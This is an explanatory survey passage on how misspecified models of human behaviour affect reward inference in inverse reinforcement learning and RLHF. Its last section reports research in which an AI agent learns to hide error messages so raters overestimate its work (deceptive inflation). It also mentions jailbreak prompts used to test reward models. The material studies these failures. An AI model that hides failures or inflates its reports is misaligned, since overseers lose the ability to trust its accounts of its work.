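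In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) doubt that any model of behaviour, learned or built by hand, can be completely right outside narrow domains.

### Language models as a source of psychology

Language models are trained on a great deal of psychology, so a learner could use one to judge whether a choice looks like a mistake. Horter and colleagues tried this on people's comparisons of a language model's answers. In one classic question, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller, even though the combination can't be more likely than either part alone.

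A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that the preferred answer reflects a bias, and the learner sets β for that comparison:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a comparison with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05, and one with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95. At the start of training, a comparison's influence is proportional to its β, so one sound comparison outweighs three biased ones.

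Horter and colleagues simulated comparisons in which the biased answer won three times out of four. A model trained on them with a fixed β answered under 2% of the test questions correctly. With the judge, the model answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 42.4% for a model that had no such training.

The judge in this test was a small model from 2023, and it scored some biases backwards. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores. The labels served the same purpose as known rewards, because they showed the learner which way to read the scores. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases that the judge then recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four on which it was close to guessing. A much stronger judge, tested on a smaller set of questions, was right 98% of the time and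 needed no correction.

A language model that can recognise a bias may still be a poor stand-in for a biased person. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) finds that larger models answered questions about preferences more like people do, but answered questions about beliefs more rationally. A person simulated this way would share people's preferences but not their errors about probability. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, so newer models may behave differently.

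*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) raises a more basic worry, that language models take any choice as evidence of a preference. Choosing two dollars over one yen reveals almost nothing about whether someone would prefer one dollar to one yen, but a model may conclude that they prefer dollars. The paper also proposes that models imitate biases even when the training text identifies them as biases. If so, a model trained on the psychology literature could learn to make the errors that the literature warns about.

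Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend it for errors that psychologists have long documented, and all their test questions had an answer that counted as correct. Probability theory can settle the question about Linda, but not how much someone really wants a box of chocolates if the price they would pay depends on the last digits of their social security number.

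## How far can a small error in the human model mislead the machine?

Even if no human model is exactly right, inference can be useful as long as a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the human model can sometimes cause a large error in the inferred reward, but that under certain conditions the reward error stays in proportion to the model error. Skalse and Abate study the same question in several papers and find much less reason for confidence.

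Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence. Write π\*(a) for the probability that the person takes action a, and π̃(a) for the probability that the model gives that action under the same reward function. The divergence is

$$D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a) \ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the model's predictions match the person's behavior and infinite if the person does something the model gives zero probability. If a person takes a dry route 80% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is about 0.013. In the coffee example, the wrong choice set is a large error by this measure. It produces a divergence of 3.8, because the learner's model gives someone who wants the cup upright only a 2% chance of ending up with either of the two outcomes the user could manage.

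They measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̃ (feature weights, for example) and the true parameters θ\*. They chose this over the reward a robot would lose by acting on θ̃ because the robot may work in an unseen environment, and in some environments even a tiny difference between two reward functions can cause a large loss.

### A tiny error with a large effect

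The discouraging theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to push a joystick. For any such task, any human model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward function, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. Hong and colleagues put the squared error at more than half of the largest possible. Their argument supports only a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of the range is wrong by at most half the range, and squaring that half gives a quarter.

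A person who misleads the learner can be constructed by starting from the human model and changing it only in tiny regions around the actions the learner observed. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a parameter near 0 generally prefers low numbers, and someone with a parameter near 1 prefers high ones. This person's parameter is near 0, but they have an unusual preference for numbers in a tiny interval next to 1. The learner sees them pick 1 and infers a parameter near 1.

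Suppose the model gives the tiny interval a probability of one in a trillion, and the person picks from it one time in a thousand. The divergence is only about 0.02, because the person's choices match the model the other 99.9% of the time. The theorem requires every observed action to be the person's most likely one, but this doesn't rule out very improbable data. With continuous actions, "most likely" means having the highest probability density, and a very narrow interval can have the highest density even if the person rarely picks from it. The probability that the person picks from this interval ten times in a row is 10⁻³⁰. Hong and colleagues also consider the construction unlikely to arise in practice.

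### When the error stays in proportion

Their encouraging theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

The average on the left is over possible data sets, and the one on the right is over the states the person visits. The model therefore only has to be accurate in those states and under the true reward function. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c.

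With unlimited data, the learner picks the parameters θ̃ under which its model fits best. Because of the curvature, the true parameters θ\* fit worse than these by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². At the true parameters, the model falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the divergence, so the difference in fit can't be larger than the divergence. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the learner's model, where a designer can check it. Hong and colleagues assume it for the person's behaviour as well.

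To see how tight the bound is, suppose a person chooses between a dry and a muddy route, with a penalty θ for mud between 0 and 1. A Boltzmann-rational person takes the dry route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)). At β = 2, c is 0.42. If θ is 0.5, the model predicts the dry route 73% of the time. If the person instead takes it 80% of the time, the learner infers a penalty of 0.69. The error is 0.19, and the theorem's upper bound is 0.25.

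At β = 10, c falls to 0.0045. The model predicts the dry route 99.3% of the time, and if the person takes it 97% of the time, the learner's error is 0.15. The theorem allows an error of 3.1, which is three times the range of θ. The guarantee is weak for careful people because the model predicts nearly the same behaviour for nearly every penalty in the range.

The condition also requires that no action become less likely and then more likely again as a parameter rises. This fails easily when people plan ahead, although it seems natural that raising the value of chocolate shouldn't make someone switch to vanilla. Suppose the road north leads to two cafés, one worth θ and the other worth 10 − θ, while the road south leads to one worth 6. North is the better choice if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. At β = 1, a person goes north 88% of the time if θ is 2, 27% if it is 5, and 88%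 again if it is 8. If other evidence slightly favours 2 over 8, a small error in the human model can make the learner choose the wrong value. Hong and colleagues give a similar example in a grid of nine squares.

Strong log-concavity also rules out partial identifiability. If two different sets of parameters predicted the same behaviour, the downward curve of the log-probabilities would make every action more likely at the point halfway between them. That is impossible because the probabilities have to add up to one.

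Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for two biases. If the person's discount factor differs from the assumed one, or the person misjudges where actions lead, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias. But the constants are very large. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, the bound is 500. These results show that the divergence vanishes as the bias does, but they don't show how small the bias must be to keep the divergence small.

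### Testing the hopeful result

Hong and colleagues then tested more natural errors. In three simulated grids of 8 by 4 squares, a person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, with lava along the way. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. The simulated people either underestimated how often moves went astray or gave too little weight to later rewards. In both cases, a small divergence led to a small reward error, which grew less than proportionally to the divergence.

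They found the same in *Lunar Lander*, where the learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. One simulated player misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed sideways, and another hadn't finished learning to play.

For the test with real people, the researchers recorded ten players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the learner's human model step by step from near-perfect play to the imitation policy. The reward error shrank smoothly as the model got closer to that policy.

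This is encouraging, but in every experiment the learner estimated only one number. Its reward functions could not represent a dislike of lava or a preference for long walks, so it could not confuse one with the other. The experiments also used a single imitation policy to represent the real players, and that same policy was the most accurate human model tested, so the error for that model was bound to be small.

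### Which reward functions does behaviour leave open?

Skalse and Abate begin with partial identifiability, the ambiguity that Hong and colleagues set aside. They treat a human model as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. Partial identifiability means that f(R₁) = f(R₂) for two different reward functions. This is harmless if R₁ and R₂ differ in nothing the robot will need to know.

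One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Here Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99, and Φ is 1,000 at a café and zero everywhere else. The person then gains 990 on arriving at the café and loses 1,000 on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for 990, and the two cancel. The new reward function looks very different but leads to the same choices.

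A second source is redistribution, which shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other.

They then call a human model f robust to a person who behaves according to g if the learner always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. In symbols, whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ must be equivalent. The definition also requires that f can explain any behavior g produces, and that the learner would infer an equivalent reward function if f were correct. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The learner has unlimited data throughout.

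They apply this to three human models. The first assumes the person always chooses perfectly, and the second is the Boltzmann model. In the third, the maximum-causal-entropy model, the person maximises total reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping their future choices random. This roughly describes someone who is reluctant to rely on plans that one slip would ruin, such as a train journey with tight connections.

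| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

The Boltzmann model is therefore much safer than assuming perfect choice. If the robot only needs to find the best policy, the model can handle strange patterns of noise, but it fails when a bias makes a worse action the most common one, as with the naive diner who ends up eating donuts. A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred rewards.

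### A slightly wrong picture of the world

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong dynamics (the probabilities of where each action leads). In the café example, if the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the reward function with the extra 990 and −1,000 fits the person's behaviour as well as the true one does. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.98, the later loss counts for only 980. A robot that adopts this reward function and discounts as the person does will calculate a gain of 10 from every visit to the café, and may make a detour to get it.

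For the dynamics, suppose a person can take a long road, worth 0, or a shortcut across wet ground. The person arrives dry 90% of the time, but the learner thinks the chance is 80%. From how often the person takes the shortcut, the learner works out correctly that it is worth 1 on average. It then needs rewards for arriving dry and arriving wet that average to 1 under its own assumption. All of these fit:

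| Reward for arriving dry | Reward for arriving wet | Average at 80% dry | Average at 90% dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −7 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| −9 | 41 | 1 | −4 |

If the learner settles on the rewards in the last row and someone then corrects its estimate of the chance of arriving dry, the robot will avoid the shortcut that the person prefers. A smaller error can cause the same problem. If the learner had assumed an 89% chance, rewards of −54 for arriving dry and 446 for arriving wet would fit the person's behaviour, but the shortcut's average reward would be −4 after the correction.

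Those rewards are implausible. If the learner excluded rewards under which people prefer arriving wet to arriving dry, the shortcut would average at least 1 in every remaining row at the true 90%, and the robot would take it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the learner is restricted to certain reward functions. For example, if only one move in the environment carries a reward, a wrong discount factor can't change which policies are best.

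The 2023 paper also suggested that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics were nearly right, the inferred best policies would presumably be similar to the true ones. Checking this required a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are.

### Measuring the distance between preferences

The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a poor guide to whether they express similar preferences. Suppose one person's rewards for three routes are 3, 2 and 1, and another's are 30, 20 and 10. The distance is about 34, even though their preferences are the same. If a third person's rewards are 0.01, 0 and −0.01 and a fourth's are the reverse, they disagree completely, but the distance is only about 0.03.

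Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance called STARC. For each reward function, it considers all the versions that potential shaping and redistribution can produce, and takes the one with the smallest overall size. It scales this version to length one. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between the two results:

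$$d(R_1, R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\,s(R_1) - s(R_2)\,\|$$

where s(R) is the scaled version of R. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. For a single choice among routes, the calculation amounts to subtracting the average reward and rescaling. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 3, 1, 2 are 0.5 apart: they agree on the best route but swap the other two. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal reward functions, but by their formula those are about 0.71 apart.

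The distance is useful because it bounds regret. If two reward functions are close, a robot that improves its policy under one can't lower its reward under the other by much, relative to the difference between the best and worst policies. If they are far apart, some policy change raises reward under one but lowers it substantially under the other.

This distance makes robustness a matter of degree. A Boltzmann learner's error stays below a threshold exactly when the person behaves as a Boltzmann-rational person would with some reward function within that threshold of their own. But for the discount factor and the dynamics, the 2024 paper unexpectedly proves that no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible, however small the mistake. The proof uses the same trick as the café and the wet shortcut, making the shifted rewards large enough to outweigh everything else.

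They also show that no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to every small change in behaviour. For example, a person with β = 1 picks an option 50.25% of the time if it is better than the alternative by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. A prediction error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to confuse two opposite preferences, which are a distance of 1 apart.

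That example is less alarming than it sounds, because a person with 0.01 at stake hardly cares which option the robot picks. STARC doesn't reflect this because its rescaling discards the size of the stakes. Skalse and Abate show that requiring every reward function to have the same overall size doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward function larger without making the person's preferences stronger. Their argument would no longer apply to the Boltzmann model if every candidate reward function still expressed a definite preference after the shaping was removed, and none was extremely large.

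### Why the two lines of theory disagree

The results conflict most clearly over the discount factor. Hong and colleagues prove that a small mistake in it leads to a proportionally small reward error, while Skalse and Abate prove that no mistake is small enough to be safe. Both can be right because their assumptions never hold together. The café argument requires two reward functions that lead to exactly the same behaviour, and strong log-concavity, which Hong and colleagues assume, rules out any such pair.

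The two papers also differ in what counts as failure. Hong and colleagues average over the states a person visits and over possible data sets. For Skalse and Abate, one pair of reward functions is enough to show that a model isn't robust, even if one of the pair is implausible, such as a function that gives a reward of 446 for getting wet. Skalse and Abate suggest making the analysis more probabilistic by restricting it to a set of likely reward functions. If the true reward function is in the set with 95% probability, and the learner picks from the set whenever it can, then any guarantee that holds within the set holds with 95% probability.

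Their distances suit different situations. The distance between parameters makes sense if a designer has already chosen a few meaningful features and fixed their scale, but it would be misleading for rewards that the learner can shape and rescale freely. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues on this point, and also for assuming a unique best-fitting reward function and leaving strong log-concavity largely unexamined.

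Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that if the human model is correct, the ambiguity causes no trouble as long as the robot acts in the environment where it learned. It can cause trouble when the robot moves to a new one, as when someone corrects the chance of arriving dry. But a robot that stays in the original environment could often just imitate the person, so inferring a reward function is most useful when the environment changes, which is when the guarantees fail.

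Demonstrations from several environments can help. In the wet-shortcut example, seeing the same person choose on a day when the chance of arriving dry is 60% would distinguish the four rows of the table, provided the learner knows the correct chance on both days. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose which environment to see next. It first tries each in turn, then collects demonstrations where they should reduce its remaining uncertainty most. This produced rewards that transferred as well as those from other methods, with as few as a fifth of the demonstrations. If the human model is wrong, the extra loss grows in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour under that model.

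How much a small error matters therefore depends heavily on which reward functions the learner can choose from. A robot whose reward function uses a few well-chosen features with limited weights is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting, although their condition can still fail when people plan ahead. A learner that can assign any reward to any move is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. But using fewer features risks leaving out one that matters.

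### When the right human model is not enough

A person's preferences can be ambiguous even if the learner knows exactly how that person discounts later rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, like the hungry person in the donut example.

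For a person at home, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than staying at home, which is worth 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person therefore joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees this and stays at home. The paper adds a third type, the resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

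All three kinds of people behave exactly as before if the rewards change to 14 for joining, −46 for exercising and −30 for going home from the gym, with the benefits still worth 30. At home, joining and exercising is worth 14 − 46/2 + 30/3, which is again 1. At the gym, exercising is again worse than leaving by 1.

Suppose a robot advises the person without discounting the future. The right advice depends on which reward function the person has, and their behaviour can't show this. Under the first reward function, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so the robot should encourage it. Under the second, it is worth 14 − 46 + 30 = −2, so the robot should tell the person to stay at home.

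Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very general. In nearly any environment where every task eventually ends, behaviour under one kind of discounting leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine the best behaviour under another, unless the two give the same weight to a reward one step away. This makes it harder to build a robot that helps people resist temptation. Modelling hyperbolic discounting correctly can improve the robot's predictions, but it isn't enough to work out what the person would want if they were more patient. The learner also needs information about the rewards, for example that signing up for a gym doesn't in itself give anyone a reward of 14.

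### Keeping every reward function that fits

Another response is to assume less about people's mistakes and accept a less definite answer, the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function compatible with what the learner has seen. If the person is optimal, these are the reward functions under which their behaviour is best. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) also defines the set for a person whose behaviour falls short of the best by an amount within a known range.

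*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies this to several people who share a goal but have different skills. For each person, the designer declares an upper limit ε on how much reward that person loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. It doesn't need to assume a pattern of errors, so it doesn't use the Boltzmann formula.

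In the coffee example, the user who spills 75% loses 0.75 if they want the cup upright and 0.25 if they want the coffee spilled. With a loss limit of 0.8, the learner keeps both reward functions, so the clumsy user's demonstration neither misleads it nor helps it choose between them. Suppose a second person with the same goal spills only 10%, with a limit of 0.2. That person would lose 0.9 under "spill", so the learner discards "spill" and keeps "upright".

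Adding a person either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks if the new person spends enough time on actions nobody has shown before and has a low enough limit. They also prove that the learner can come close to the reward functions that explain perfect behaviour even if nobody in the data is close to perfect, provided that the people's different limits and weaknesses together rule out each seriously wrong reward function. An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), showed that imperfect demonstrators can shrink the set, but assumed that the learner also had a perfect demonstrator.

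Kim and colleagues construct data sets on which two standard methods keep a substantial error while the error of the feasible set becomes arbitrarily small. One is a maximum-entropy learner with a separate β for each person, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. The maximum-entropy method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even if they do it out of habit or lack of skill. In experiments on a grid and in fine-tuning language models, their approach did better than the methods they compared it with.

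The robot still has to decide what to do with a set of reward functions. The set always includes some useless ones, such as one that scores everything equally. Planning for the worst case can also fail. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example with unlimited rewards where, for every policy in a new environment, some compatible reward function makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. The robot then can't use the worst case to choose between policies. Kim and colleagues avoid unlimited rewards by requiring them to be non-negative and add up to one, and they use further rules to pick a reward function from the set.

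The guarantees also require the declared limits to be high enough. If the designer believes the joystick user loses at most 0.5, the learner discards "upright" and keeps "spill", the same mistake it made with the wrong choice set. To set the limit well, the designer must know how much the user loses because of limited abilities and controls.

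## Do these assumptions matter when language models are trained on comparisons?

Chatbot developers rely on the Boltzmann rule too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts their picks. The language model is then trained to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the reward model is then implicit in the language model.

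Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response a to response b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\exp(r(a))}{\exp(r(a)) + \exp(r(b))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-[r(a) - r(b)])}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β absorbed into the scale of the reward, so the probability of choosing one option over the other depends only on the difference between their rewards.

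The assumption about which options raters chose between seems safe here, because the developer showed them both responses. But the model of the raters can still be wrong about how they judge, whether they agree, what they can see and how similar the responses are. Disagreement and missing information cause problems even when raters compare two complete answers. Errors about how raters judge arise mostly when they judge parts of a longer task, and errors about similarity arise mostly when they choose from a longer list.

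### Judging by what might have been

When a task takes many steps, raters often compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments. Researchers usually assume that raters tend to prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. In one segment, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while in the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher sum because it includes no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

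They propose that raters judge a segment by its regret, which here means the reward it gives up compared with the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. If every action has a certain outcome, this is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\text{sum of rewards in } \sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where V\*(s) is the most reward anyone could still collect from state s. The Boltzmann rule then applies to minus the regret.

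In an example from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the rewards in two segments both sum to −2, but one segment has a regret of 4. This can happen if, for example, each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. Two steps towards the goal leave three more, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave seven more, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A model based on sums predicts that a rater is equally likely to pick either segment, while the regret model predicts a 98% chance that the rater picks the one heading for the goal.

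Knox and colleagues tested this on 50 people recruited online, who compared short trips by a delivery van in a grid after learning what each event earned or cost. On their 1,812 preferences, the average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the model based on sums and 0.69 for guessing. The gap is modest, partly because people sometimes answered "same", and no model can get below 0.69 on those answers. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, and both models led to it when there were many. But the model based on sums had done worse than random driving without a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers collected solely to help it.

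Comparing segments by their summed reward can also lose information that no amount of data would restore. If the reward for each step changes from −1 to +1, the best plan becomes avoiding the goal for as long as possible. But the change adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so every comparison comes out as before. Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, preferences based on regret always determine the best policies.

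The distinction mostly disappears in ordinary chatbot training. The rater compares two finished answers to the same prompt, and the training method treats each answer as a single step, so the rater doesn't have to imagine how either would continue. The distinction could matter again when raters judge half a conversation, a partial chain of reasoning or an agent's unfinished task.

One remedy is to change the learner's model. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with RePO, a version of DPO adapted to regret. DPO scores a response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the original. RePO's score also depends on how far the rest of the response departs from what the trained model would have written. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, RePO's length-adjusted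 win rate was 36.6% with a small Qwen3 model, compared with 23.9% for DPO, and 55.1% with a larger one, compared with 32.9%.

However, KTO, a method that models loss aversion instead of regret, beat RePO on another chat benchmark at both model sizes and on all five mathematics benchmarks with the larger model. The training comparisons were also synthetic. RePO looks like a useful training method, but its success is weak evidence that human raters judge by regret.

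The other remedy is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, returned to the delivery grid and tried three ways of doing this:

- Showing people each segment's sum or regret moved their preferences significantly towards the matching model. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because it requires knowing the true reward function.
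- Training people to calculate one of the two also worked. When people then moved to a different game, training on sums still had a significant effect, but training on regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out.
- Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards sums. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference.

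In a version of the grid with random outcomes, a question designed to elicit a third model instead moved people significantly towards the regret model. The groups in the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people each, so the failures may be weak evidence. Untrained people were already closer to the regret model, which left less room for improvement and supports the earlier finding.

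Answers that fit the assumed model better don't necessarily yield better rewards. People trained to use sums followed that model closely, but the rewards inferred from their answers were comparatively poor. The researchers attribute this to the information that sums lose. If a developer can choose how raters answer, it makes sense to pick a method that reveals more about what the raters want, even if a simpler one is easier to follow.

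### Raters who disagree

A reward model normally gives each response one score, although the comparisons come from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects the raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed or what mood they were in.

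In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and the company asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of reward from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to do the most good on average. But only 20% of users prefer the response that mentions it. The reward model therefore scores that response lower by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and training makes the chatbot stop mentioning the grant.

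With more than two responses, the outcome need not follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a long answer to a medium one and a medium one to a short one, while the other 45% like the medium answer best and the long one least:

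| Response | Against long | Against medium | Against short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Medium | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Short | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The medium answer gets the highest reward, even though a majority prefers the long one to either alternative. That may be a sensible compromise, but nobody deliberately chose it. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer the short answer to the medium one, the averages would become 55% for long, 45% for medium and 50% for short, and they would get the long answer they wanted.

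The ranking matches average benefit if the disagreement amounts to the same kind of random noise for every response. If some responses divide people more than others do, no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a student who badly needs the grant and one who is mildly curious about it give the same answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should at least detect such disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains the model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. The responses themselves explained 0.63 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.53 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.41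 for the two combined, which shows that the input was missing relevant information.

They also gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The last column shows how often each model agreed with raters about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
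|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly object to. The version that used the average of the range did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary reward model. These tests measured only how reward models ranked existing answers, not what a chatbot trained with those models would write.

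This kind of caution could also hurt the low-income students. If leaving out the grant is worth 0 to everyone and mentioning it is worth between −1 and 10, choosing by the lowest value means leaving it out. Predicting a range can show a developer that raters disagree about the grant, but someone still has to decide whose preferences should count for more.

### Raters who see only part of the work

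When a chatbot searches the web or runs commands on a computer, the rater may see only its summary or a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened and follows the Boltzmann rule using the expected total reward under that belief. In reward-rational choice terms, the belief is the grounding function, which connects what is on the screen to the trajectories it might represent. Standard RLHF leaves out this belief and treats what the rater saw as what happened.

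In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, a failure with a hidden error −1.2 and no attempt 0. If the installation works half the time, installing with errors visible is worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.4.

A rater who sees no message about the software can't tell whether the agent failed quietly or never tried. If the rater puts the probability of a hidden failure at 20%, the rater values the silent log at −0.24. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.24) = 0.88, so training teaches the agent to hide them. If the rater puts the probability at 90%, hiding errors appears to be worth only 0.46, and the agent installs the software openly.

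Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. A rater who is too suspicious can cause a different failure, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, it may fill the log with details the user doesn't want, because the rater would take silence to mean it had done nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy RLHF settles on must show at least one of these failures if three conditions hold: what the rater sees depends only on what happened, the policy isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to the rater. DPO has the same problem, because it learns from the same judgements.

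Their examples are deliberately tiny, but they cite 2024 experiments by Denison et al. and Wen et al. in which language models became deceptive after training with raters who had limited information or time.

If the developer knows what raters believe, the learner can use those beliefs to interpret their answers. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases with simulated raters. Standard RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of them, but a version given the raters' beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't fully determine the rewards.

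The remaining ambiguity is a serious obstacle because even a learner with a perfect model of the rater could learn to hide errors. After a successful installation, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so raters' answers reveal only the average reward of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. A reward function can fit every answer while greatly overvaluing success with errors hidden, if it undervalues success without hiding enough to compensate. Similarly, a learner in the previous section could infer absurd rewards for arriving wet.

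If no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs leads only to a small error in the inferred rewards. But someone still has to find out what raters believe, and people don't hold beliefs about the entire state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work. Developers could also pay for complete inspections of some of the agent's work, or let raters question the model about what they can't see, although questioning would require a way to get truthful answers.

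### Responses that mean the same thing

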